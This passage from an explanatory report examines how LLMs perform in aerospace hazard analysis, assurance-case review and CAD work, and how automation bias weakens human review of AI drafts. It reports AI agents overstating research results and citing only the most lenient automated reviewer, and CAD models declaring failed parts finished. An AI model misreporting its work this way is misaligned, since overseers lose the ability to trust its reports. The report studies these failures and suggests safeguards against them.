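2. The prompt lists the fields of an incident report and the values each may take. In some versions it also includes three past reports with the same outcome.
3. The LLM fills in the fields and writes a narrative of the event from an operator's point of view.
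4. The analyst gets the scenario with a plausibility score and links to the most similar reports in a set that the researchers had held back from the model.

Mascia and colleagues tested three small models from 2024, with and without the three examples. They also tried fine-tuning, which here meant further training on 1,000 past reports. Each of the 12 configurations produced 200 scenarios. A scenario counted as valid if it had the right format, all the required fields, only permitted values and the requested outcome. This is verification in a narrow sense, since a scenario could pass and still make no operational sense. The share of *invalid* scenarios was:

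| Model | Original, no examples | Original, three examples | Fine-tuned, no examples | Fine-tuned, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Ministral-8B | 47% | 23% | 98% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5 | 39% | 43% | 86% | 81% |

Mascia and colleagues report that adding examples to the prompt improved the validity of scenarios by about 52% in relative terms. On average, the share of valid scenarios rose from 38% to 58%. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuned Llama, which kept writing scenarios with the wrong outcome when it had no examples. For the three models without fine-tuning, the valid share rose only from 70% to 74%, and two of them did worse with examples. A team that read only the 52% figure might add examples to its prompt and get more invalid scenarios.

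To measure realism, the researchers compared each scenario with the 1,993 held-back reports and kept the closest match. For the fields, they used the Jaccard distance:

$$d = 1 - \frac{|E_g \cap E_t|}{|E_g \cup E_t|}$$

Here *E*<sub>g</sub> is the set of factors in the generated scenario and *E*<sub>t</sub> the set in the real report. The numerator is the number of factors they share, and the denominator is the number of distinct factors across both. The result ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1, when they share no factors. For the narratives, the researchers used BARTScore, which uses another language model to score how similar two texts are.

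Examples lowered the original Llama's average distance from 0.80 to 0.54. If each report had 14 factors, that would be roughly the difference between sharing five of them and sharing nine. The researchers chose this version as their best, although 13% of its scenarios were invalid. The fine-tuned Llama without examples had a lower average distance, 0.44, but only 5 of its 200 scenarios were valid and could be included in that average.

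A second version, HaGen+, takes the choice of factors away from the LLM. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate combinations and keeps the best, selects the factors, and the LLM only writes the narrative. The algorithm looks for combinations with a high plausibility score:

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\delta_k(x)}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

The scenario *x* has *p* causes. For each group size *k*, *δ*<sub>k</sub> is the number of different groups of *k* causes that appear together in a past report with the chosen outcome, and the denominator is the number of possible groups of that size. Suppose the causes are icing and darkness, and the outcome is a declared emergency. If each cause has appeared in a report with that outcome, but never both in the same report, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a maximum of 2. One such report with both causes would raise the score to 2.

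Fixing the structure this way made invalid factor sets impossible. It also made the narratives more consistent, cutting the standard deviation of their realism scores from 0.12 to 0.02. But the algorithm's factors were only about as close to real reports as the LLM's.

### Resemblance to past reports

Even a perfect realism score wouldn't show that a new hazard is real. A scenario scores higher the more it resembles something that has already happened, so the safest way to score well is to repeat an old incident. HaGen+ requires only a small minimum difference from past events. A real hazard that nobody has reported would score badly, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge when they call their measure conservative.

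The score can also be too high, because factors that appear together in a report did not necessarily act together to cause the event. For example, a report on an emergency landing may mention both icing and a communication breakdown when only one of them contributed. Showing that a new combination is dangerous requires identifying the mechanism and then checking it by calculation, test or expert review, but the study had no expert ratings.

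The source data also has gaps. People report voluntarily, mostly about events they noticed and survived, so catastrophes are underrepresented. The researchers also dropped the fields describing a second aircraft, which limits what HaGen can suggest about collisions. The problem would be worse for the invented rocket stage, because no database of past flights covers its vent line. Mascia and colleagues intend the scenarios as suggestions for qualified analysts, and a few strange ones do little harm for that purpose.

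### Architecture models and safety arguments

Engineers also use LLMs to write system architecture models, which record a system's elements and how they relate. Marini and Krus (2026) review this work in *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* and find that standard chatbots give incomplete results that only partly follow the request, while applications built for the purpose do better. One system from 2025 provided significant help with design specifications. Like HaGen+, it supplied some of the structure from outside the LLM, in this case as a defined vocabulary of design elements.

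Marini and Krus also explain why a model can omit something that was in its input. LLMs tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long input than of material near either end, and ambiguous or conflicting passages make this worse. This evidence is from general research on language models, and Marini and Krus know of no research on these effects in systems engineering. In the hazard table example, the model might still have overlooked the vent line if the engineer had pasted in a 200-page description that mentioned it on page 110. Saving the input would make it possible to confirm that the information was there and that the error needed a different fix.

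The next stage of safety work is the assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. These documents are normally long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that an assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Human reviewers can end up checking its presentation instead of its argument.

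Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, put them into prompts, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review several assurance cases from health care, the automotive industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and the researchers concluded that LLMs can be effective assistants. But the models sometimes invented content or made comments too general to be useful, so human reviewers still had to refine the reviews. The three numerical measures were coherence, usefulness and informativeness. They don't show how many real flaws a model missed, which a program would most want to know before relying on an AI reviewer.

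Marini and Krus cite a 2025 NASA report by Graydon and Lehman that highlights LLMs' "lack of matter-of-factness" in writing assurance cases. An assurance case is a persuasive document, and a model that writes persuasively can make weak evidence sound adequate.

### Calculations and open-ended research

The strongest evidence in AI's favor comes from physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In October they reported that GPT-6 Astra, when able to search the web and to write and run scripts, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Without web access it scored 92%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading accepts the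 different choices the agents made.

One of the problems, which would be familiar to an aerospace engineer, is to find the width of the disturbances that develop at a given height above a flat plate when fluid flows over it. The solver has to set up a three-dimensional simulation, solve the equations of fluid flow, extract the velocities at that height and calculate the width from them. The prompt gives no hints about these steps.

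Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. An engineer who needs the peak pressure in a tank when a regulator sticks open therefore has a good reason to use one, and a disagreement with a hand calculation is no longer a good reason to assume that the model is wrong. The choice of model matters a lot, however, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got only 54% right with web access. The graders also checked only the final answer, so the test did not measure whether an agent describes its work accurately.

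AI agents do much worse on open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test that gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both reports. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the research team, says the agents proposed promising directions and then dropped them based on poor data. When their own reviews criticized the work, the agents added caveats and continued.

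R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents had several automated review tools, which disagreed. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The equivalent in a rocket program would be a hazard report that mentions only the one favorable review. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI likewise found, in its own test of automated AI research, that models' write-ups overstated their results.

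Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the reports and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, with a check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. But the result fits the view of Chandra and colleagues, who point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a good question and turned it into something calculable.

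Overstatement also takes a long time to detect, because the reviewer has to compare the report with a record of the work. A reviewer with only an afternoon would probably read the summary instead. In the two-paper test, the researchers spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which evaluates agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 194 tool calls and 1.7 hours.

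### Why a hazard search is harder to grade

A calculation like those in *TheoPhysEval* has one answer, and a second person can work it out independently. A hazard search has no answer key. Siddique defines the quality of a safety analysis as the share of all safety-critical issues that it identifies:

$$Q = \frac{|S_{\text{identified}}|}{|S|}$$

Here *S* is the complete set of issues, and nobody knows how large it is. If an analysis has found 40 real hazards, *Q* is 100% when there are 40 in total and 80% when there are 50. Siddique argues that no one can verify completeness before a system is in use, since some failures are discovered only through incidents, often years later. Experts also disagree for legitimate reasons. He expects five experienced engineers analyzing the same system to produce five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine. The severity of a failure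 also depends on the setting, so engineers who agreed on a list of failures could still rate some of them differently.

The invented hazard table involves both kinds of work. Once someone has thought of ice in the vent line, a model like GPT-6 Astra could probably calculate how fast the tank pressure would rise, but its skill at that calculation does not ensure that anyone asks for it. Parts of a hazard analysis are closed questions, as the test on 75 pairs of hazards and losses showed, and it is reasonable to trust a good model more with those than with the search for hazards.

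Engineers could measure omissions by testing a model on an old system whose accidents are well documented. But the model's training data may include the accident reports, in which case the test would measure memorization.

### How much applies to current models

Nearly all of the hazard-analysis results come from old models. Charalampidou and colleagues used ChatGPT-4, and the studies by Lee and Raeisdanaei both included GPT-4o. HaGen's models were also small, and Mascia and colleagues say that newer ones may perform better. No known public test has run a late-2026 model through a full hazard analysis, so 19% to 37% valid scenarios is a poor estimate of what a program would get today. Given the physics results, a current model would probably produce far fewer false rows.

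It might also find more of the real hazards, but that is harder to establish. A fair test would need an unpublished design and a reference list from several independent teams of experts. Even then, the score would only measure the share of the experts' hazards that the model found. If the model listed a hazard that none of the experts had thought of, they would have to investigate whether it was real.

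## How human reviewers miss AI errors

Programs usually count on an engineer's review to catch errors in an AI draft, but automation bias makes that review less reliable than it looks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias leads to. A *commission error* is adopting wrong output without evaluating it critically, and an *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

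An engineer reviewing the invented hazard table would make a commission error if she approved an undersized relief valve because the table listed it as the control. She would make an omission error if she never thought about ice in the vent line because no row mentioned it. Omission errors are the greater worry in a hazard analysis, but commission errors are easier to study because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count the people who accept it, as most of the experiments below do.

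### An experiment with 2,784 people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. The results in the original paper are less clear-cut. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had online workers in the United States check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors.

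They randomly varied three things: whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They then measured performance on the other seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

People who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work seems to have made them reluctant to reject suggestions. Accepting more errors in order to question fewer correct entries would be a bad trade for a hazard table, where a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary question.

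Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. People who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate than skeptics, although fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics may explain their better results.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of suggestions taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. This resembles the difference between verifying a hazard table and validating it. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task.

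### Experts doing realistic work

Engineers may be more careful than online workers checking emissions figures, who have little at stake. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs. When studies of this kind did find automation bias, the evidence was much weaker than in studies of crowd workers, who might be judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from people who have no incentive to review the advice properly.

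Their count is rough because the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown that follows covers ten. Beck's bonus had no effect, which also counts somewhat against their explanation, although the bonus was only £0.75.

A later trial found that errors in AI recommendations considerably lowered doctors' diagnostic scores. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, while the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment,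 the gap was 14 points.

Experienced reviewers miss fewer AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

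Both comparisons are between bad advice and good advice, so some of the gap may come from the loss of useful help. Neither shows how the same doctors would have done without advice.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. On average, the specialists were more accurate with the AI. The researchers also compared each answer with a 25% threshold, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), a specialist's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the second was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. In 29 cases, the AI corrected a specialist's mistake.

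So the AI did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though it reduced the average error. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation, because specialists asked the same question twice would not always give the same answer, even without an AI. Experts appear to resist wrong advice better than the crowd-worker studies suggest, but not well enough for a program to treat their approval as proof that the AI is right.

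### Reviews of requirements and code

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a software engineering experiment that is closer to aerospace work. In it, 34 computer engineering students inspected the requirements for two video games, one set with ChatGPT's help and one without, looking for warning signs such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. The students were worse at finding these signs with ChatGPT, and they saved no significant time. Those who started with ChatGPT also improved less on their second inspection, which is a reason to have junior engineers learn to review without it. The participants were novices using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so experienced engineers with a current model might do better.

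*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 developers, nearly all professionals, as they reviewed small programs containing planted defects. They worked either from scratch or from a review by ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the lines it pointed to, while those working from scratch commented on a much wider range of places in the code. The developers with ChatGPT's review found more low-severity problems, but not more high-severity ones.

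This is some of the best evidence that omission errors arise because a list of problems directs people's attention and they search less elsewhere. Better AI might not fix this. When Tufano and colleagues gave the developers a review that identified every planted defect, they still focused on the listed places. The review also saved them no time, since they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

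### A model of hazard review

Siddique built a mathematical model of the same problem in hazard analysis. He uses the term *competence shadow* for the way an AI's draft narrows what an engineer considers. In the model, four mechanisms reduce a reviewer's ability to find hazards that the AI missed. Each mechanism has a value between 0 and 1, which is the share of that ability it leaves.

| Mechanism | What happens | Symbol | Example value |
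|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | α<sub>frame</sub> | 0.8 |
| Attention | The reviewer spends most of the effort checking existing rows, leaving 30% for finding missing ones | β | 0.3 |
| Doubt | The reviewer drops some of her own findings because the AI did not have them | η<sub>disagree</sub> | 0.7 |
| Shortened schedule | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for analysis, for example from 40 hours to 24 | γ | 0.6 |

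The first three values multiply to give the effective anchoring coefficient:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha_{\text{frame}} \cdot \beta \cdot \eta_{\text{disagree}} = 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.168$$

Let *q*<sub>h</sub> be the probability that a person working alone finds a given hazard, *q*<sub>AI</sub> the probability that the AI finds it, and *k* the number of people who review the draft. The expected share of all hazards in the final analysis, E[*Q*], is:

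$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = q_{AI} + (1-q_{AI})\left[1-(1-\alpha_{\text{eff}}\,\gamma\,q_h)^k\right]$$

The first term covers the hazards the AI finds, all of which the reviewers keep. The second covers the hazards it misses, multiplied by the chance that at least one reviewer finds them.

In Siddique's example, the person finds 0.85 of hazards, the AI finds 0.65, and there is one reviewer:

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.168 \times 0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.68$$

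If the rocket stage has 100 hazards, the AI lists 65 and the reviewer adds 3, for a total of 68. Working alone on the full schedule, she would have found 85. If three people review the same draft, the total rises only to 73.

### Four ways to combine human and AI analysis

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others, using the same abilities for the person and the AI:

- Reviewing an AI draft (68%): the AI writes the analysis and a person checks it.
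- Independent analysis (88%): three people and the AI each analyze the system without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- AI for supporting tasks (84%): people do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats tables and checks them against standards. The small loss from 85% allows for safety reasoning that slips into the AI's tasks by mistake.
- Human first, AI second (90%): a person completes an analysis, then asks the AI for gaps.

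For the human-first arrangement, the formula is:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = q_h + (1-q_h)\,\eta_{\text{accept}}\,(1-\rho_{\text{rev}})\,q_{AI}$$

Here *η*<sub>accept</sub>, set at 0.7, is the chance that the person accepts a hazard the AI suggests, and *ρ*<sub>rev</sub>, set at 0.3, is how far the person's list limits what the AI looks for. The person keeps all 85 of her hazards because she found them before seeing any AI output, and the AI adds about 5 of the remaining 15.

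### Checking the model's numbers

Siddique says that his values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. He cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not his specific values.

If the AI finds 65% of hazards, a reviewer would have to keep about 67% of her normal ability to find the rest in order to match the 85% she finds unaided. The example assumes she keeps 10%, so even if the mechanisms were far milder, she would still find fewer hazards with the AI draft than without it.

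A better AI would change the result, and here the paper contains an error. Siddique's condition for an AI draft with one reviewer to be at least as good as a person alone is:

$$q_{AI} \geq \frac{q_h(1-\alpha_{\text{eff}}\,\gamma)}{1-\alpha_{\text{eff}}\,\gamma\,q_h}$$

With his values, the right-hand side is about 0.84, but the paper prints 0.74. An AI that found 74% of hazards would bring the combined result to only 76%. A team that relied on the printed figure would adopt an AI that made its analysis worse.

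The 88% for independent analysis also needs a closer look. Its formula is:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = 1-\rho\,q_{\text{shared}}-(1-\rho)(1-q_h)^k(1-q_{AI})$$

*k* is the number of human analysts, *ρ* is how strongly the analysts' blind spots overlap with the AI's (0.3), and *q*<sub>shared</sub> is the probability of a shared blind spot (0.4). The 88% assumes three analysts. With one analyst, the figure falls to about 84%, just below the unaided baseline of 85%.

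That last result can't be right, because adding an AI's list to an analyst's own list doesn't remove any hazards she found. The formula subtracts 12 points for shared blind spots even though the 85% already reflects the hazards she misses. It also gives three analysts with no AI 87.8%, so nearly all the benefit in this example comes from hiring two more people.

The comparison is also uneven about time. Siddique applies the shortened schedule to the AI draft but leaves it out of the calculations for the other arrangements, although he notes that schedule pressure can affect independent and human-first work too. Treating everyone equally gives:

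| Way of working | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 85% | 51% |
| Reviewing an AI draft | 70% | 68% |
| Three people and AI, independently | 88% | 85% |
| AI for supporting tasks | 84% | 50% |
| Human first, AI second | 90% | 67% |

With 60% of the time, analyzing first has no advantage. If a program was going to cut the schedule anyway, an AI draft even does better in the model than one person working alone. These figures assume that a person with 60% of the time finds 60% as many hazards. That is probably too low, since people tend to find the obvious hazards early. Still, whether AI drafts do worse in the model depends on whether the engineer would otherwise have had enough time.

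The model also assumes that the hazards an AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the rest, and it leaves out the effect of false rows. It is useful for considering where a review might miss hazards, but a program shouldn't put the model's percentages in a safety plan.

### Analyzing first and consulting AI second

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes them think before they can proceed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche likewise report that people who form a hypothesis first can use AI more appropriately and decide more accurately.

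The most direct test of whether it helps to answer before consulting the AI had a less encouraging result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors up to six diagnostic cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the doctors who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

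Doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered before consulting the AI and 631 seconds when they started with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions raised the answer-first time to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than starting with the AI, and made the difference significant.

The AI in this trial averaged 87% by itself, better than the doctors, whereas Siddique's example assumes the person is better than the AI. With 0.75 for the person and 0.87 for the AI, his formulas give 88% for reviewing an AI draft and 86% for analyzing first, the same ranking as in the trial. The match is only suggestive, because the trial graded diagnostic reasoning rather than counting hazards. But it implies that the best order depends on who is better at the task, and no public test has established whether people or current models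 are better at hazard analysis.

A safety team has good reason to spend extra time having an engineer write her own list before she sees the AI's. The team can then compare the two lists and learn what each one misses. If she starts from the AI's list, the team learns much less.

Some ways to make people think take less effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a test in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Examining the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants thought another exercise built around "what if" questions was more helpful, so a program shouldn't choose between such methods by asking its engineers which one they like. For the hazard table, examining assumptions could mean listing what the AI must have assumed about the vent line.

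Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case that combined the ratings of three LLMs from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method costs little, but it works only if the other models detect the error, and different models can make the same mistakes. They may also be better at detecting planted errors than a missing hazard.

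Asking the AI to explain itself is less promising. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Explanations of each row in a hazard table might expose a bad row but would not reveal that a row is missing.

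### Working independently

Seeing a person's answer first can also affect an AI. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when its input included those answers, compared with 3% when it did not. The sample had only 29 cases of each kind, but the gap is large. An AI that mostly repeats the hazards an engineer has already listed provides a poor second opinion, and its agreement may give her false confidence.

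The obvious remedy is to keep the two analyses separate. The engineer works from the drawings without seeing the AI's output. Someone gives the AI the same drawings in a new session and leaves out her list, since telling the AI to ignore the list is not an adequate substitute. The team merges the two analyses only after both are done.

No published experiment has compared this arrangement with the others in hazard analysis. Tufano's results support part of the reasoning behind it, because developers who worked without an AI's review looked in more varied places, and merging varied lists should cover more of a system. However, Siddique's version needs three complete human analyses and a fourth person to reconcile them, so a program would probably reserve it for the systems most likely to kill someone.

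### Protecting review time

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the specialists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, the specialists moved further toward the AI's estimates but did not abandon correct answers more often. When they followed the AI to a wrong answer, they were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Each average covers only 19 cases, and a ten-second countdown poorly represents the pressure of a design review three weeks away.

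The two software experiments, in which AI help did not shorten the review, strengthen the case for protecting review time. AI saves time on writing a hazard table, but the checking still takes as long. A manager who sees the table appear in two minutes may assume that the whole analysis now takes less time, and any hours the manager cuts will probably come from the search for missing hazards. A program could prevent this by fixing the review hours before anyone requests the draft, though it would lose some of the savings that made AI attractive.

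Extra hours do not guarantee a better review, though. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, although a positive link appeared once they adjusted for other factors. Engineers could spend an extra day rereading the same forty rows. Using part of that day to search the drawings with the AI's table closed would be more useful.

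## Assigning AI a role and an acceptance rule for each task

Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that requiring a human to review everything an AI produces does not by itself record who the reviewer was, what they checked, or against which specification. For the invented hazard table, the same signature could mean that a safety engineer compared all forty rows with the drawings or that a manager skimmed them.

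Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, found this problem in the April 2026 record of an earlier analysis of a wing spar, the wing's main lengthwise beam. The record described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but a later audit of 22 items found that, on the surviving evidence, these checks were unrecorded human judgments. None of the 22 items had all the evidence its method of acceptance required. The engineering may still have been sound, but nobody could confirm that from the record.

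The alternative is to decide for each task what AI may do, what rule its output must meet to be accepted, and what happens if the output fails.

### Tasks reserved for people

The Aerospace Industries Association advises organizations to list the tasks they will not allow AI to perform. Its examples are final go/no-go launch decisions, override controls, coordinating emergency response, and ethical judgments in unforeseen situations. For all other tasks, it suggests choosing how closely people are involved. A person can make the decision with AI's help, supervise the AI and step in when necessary, or let the AI work alone on low-risk, well-defined tasks.

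Such a list is worth having, but it tends to cover only the last step. AI can still help prepare the recommendations behind a launch decision, as NASA's Holy Grail did. The company with the invented rocket stage would be better protected if it also barred AI from marking a hazard as closed.

Software developers have proposed similar limits. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up 35 guidelines from the accounts of 860 Microsoft developers. Some of the guidelines prohibit AI from finalizing consequential design decisions or decisions critical to security or performance. A year later, the researchers asked 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and Pfizer to rate the guidelines. Most wanted to adopt them, but the survey did not test whether the guidelines prevent errors.

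### Choosing an arrangement for each task

Tan's framework divides a project into units of work small enough for one acceptance rule to make sense. Each unit has a record that states its requirement, the acceptance rule, any fallback, the evidence needed and what the arrangement guarantees. Where possible, the record also includes a version of the requirement that a computer can check.

| Arrangement | Input | Acceptance rule | Fallback | Evidence needed | Guarantee |
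|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | An AI-produced artifact | A program accepts it only if it passes every check | Another attempt, work by a person, or a halt | Proof or tests that the checker is sound, and support for the checkable requirement | Every accepted artifact meets the checkable requirement |
| Statistical gate | AI-produced artifacts of a recurring kind, from one model version | A score must exceed a threshold set using a sample with trusted answers | Usually human review | A representative sample, trusted answers and monitoring for change | At a stated confidence, errors among accepted artifacts stay below a limit and the gate accepts at least a minimum share |
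| Human adjudication | An AI draft | An authorized person explicitly accepts it, perhaps after revising it | Revision, or work by a person | The person's authority and reasons, and a record of what AI contributed | No AI draft becomes the deliverable without recorded acceptance |
| Human judgment with AI advice | AI suggestions, labeled as advice | An authorized person produces the deliverable | Depends on the task, such as refining the analysis | The same as for adjudication | A person, not AI, produced the deliverable |
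| Retained conventional tool | Data within the tool's tested range | The established tool produces the result | A halt | Validation evidence and a stated range of use | No AI output replaces the tool's result |
| No AI | The task's ordinary inputs | People do the work | None | A record that AI did not contribute | No AI output is in the deliverable |

Every guarantee assumes valid inputs. A stress calculation can run perfectly on the wrong loads.

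The framework chooses among the arrangements by asking questions in order and stopping at the first that applies:

1. If a validated conventional tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, keep the tool.
2. If AI can't contribute anything useful, or isn't allowed to, leave it out.
3. If AI may help but may not write the deliverable, limit it to advice.
4. If the requirement has an approved checkable version and a sound checker exists, use a deterministic gate.
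5. If it has a checkable version and a calibrated statistical gate exists, use that.
6. Otherwise, have an authorized person adjudicate the AI's draft.

The team can record a planned checker as a target, but a person has to decide until the checker exists. If any required evidence is missing, the record is "not ready" and the team keeps using its existing process, without AI.

The invented hazard table would be split into several units. A script can check the format of the rows, and an established tool can calculate the tank pressure. No such check can establish whether any hazards are missing, so an authorized engineer has to judge that, and her recorded acceptance doesn't guarantee that the table is right.

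Splitting the work also creates a risk. If the engineer checks only what the script can't, anything assigned to neither goes unchecked. Tan therefore asks for evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement. That evidence is a matter of judgment, and two teams could reasonably divide the same job differently.

### The gap between a requirement and its check

A deterministic gate can give a wrong result if the checkable version of the requirement misstates what the engineers need, or if the checking software implements that version incorrectly. Engineers can test for implementation errors and can sometimes rule them out by proof. But they generally can't prove that the checkable version captures a requirement written in ordinary language. An engineer's approval means that the aerospace program has decided to rely on that version, which may still be wrong.

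In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra build computer-aided design (CAD) models from 12 written descriptions of parts and assemblies. All 12 designs met every requirement on the researchers' checklists, but one was an impeller whose blades did not fully connect to its hub, and another was a robot gripper with a pinion (a small gear) that nothing held in place. The researchers had a check for connections that secure parts or transmit motion, but it was on the checklist for designs described by their function, and the gripper was described by its geometry.

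A design can also pass its checks and then fail when someone changes it. In another test, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt 11 existing models as editable ones. Only four were valid and survived all ten dimension changes that Zou and colleagues then made. In one failure, deepening a housing closed its holes. Aerospace designs change often, so a checklist for an AI-generated part should include trial edits.

Checklists usually improve after someone finds an error they missed. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) wrote automated checks for 13 CAD tasks. Their first version passed an 8 mm thick plate with four holes that were 5 mm deep but should have gone all the way through. When they tightened the checks and regraded 519 attempts, 18 passes became failures and no failure became a pass.

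The requirement itself may be ambiguous. One task described an L-shaped bracket with a 60 by 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The checks required the wall to stand within the base, for a total depth of 40 mm. A practicing CAD engineer, who graded a sample of the parts without seeing the automated verdicts, thought the wall went outside the base, for a total of 48 mm. That task caused 10 of the 14 disagreements between the engineer and the checks. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that standard practice favors 40 mm, but a factory that read the drawing the other way would still make the wrong part.

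### When an AI declares its own work finished

An acceptance gate has to be separate from the AI's assessment of its work. Rodrigues and colleagues counted *silent failures*, in which the AI produced a valid solid and declared it done although it failed at least one requirement. When four models wrote each CAD program in a single attempt, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. In a second arrangement, the software measured each part, gave the AI the measurements, and did not accept "done" until the AI had received the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%).

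The measurements alone didn't explain the improvement. In a third arrangement, the AI got the same measurements but could declare a new version finished before seeing them. There were 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the rule, but that difference could be chance. The evidence is stronger for the share of "done" claims that were correct, which was 68% without the rule and 96% with it.

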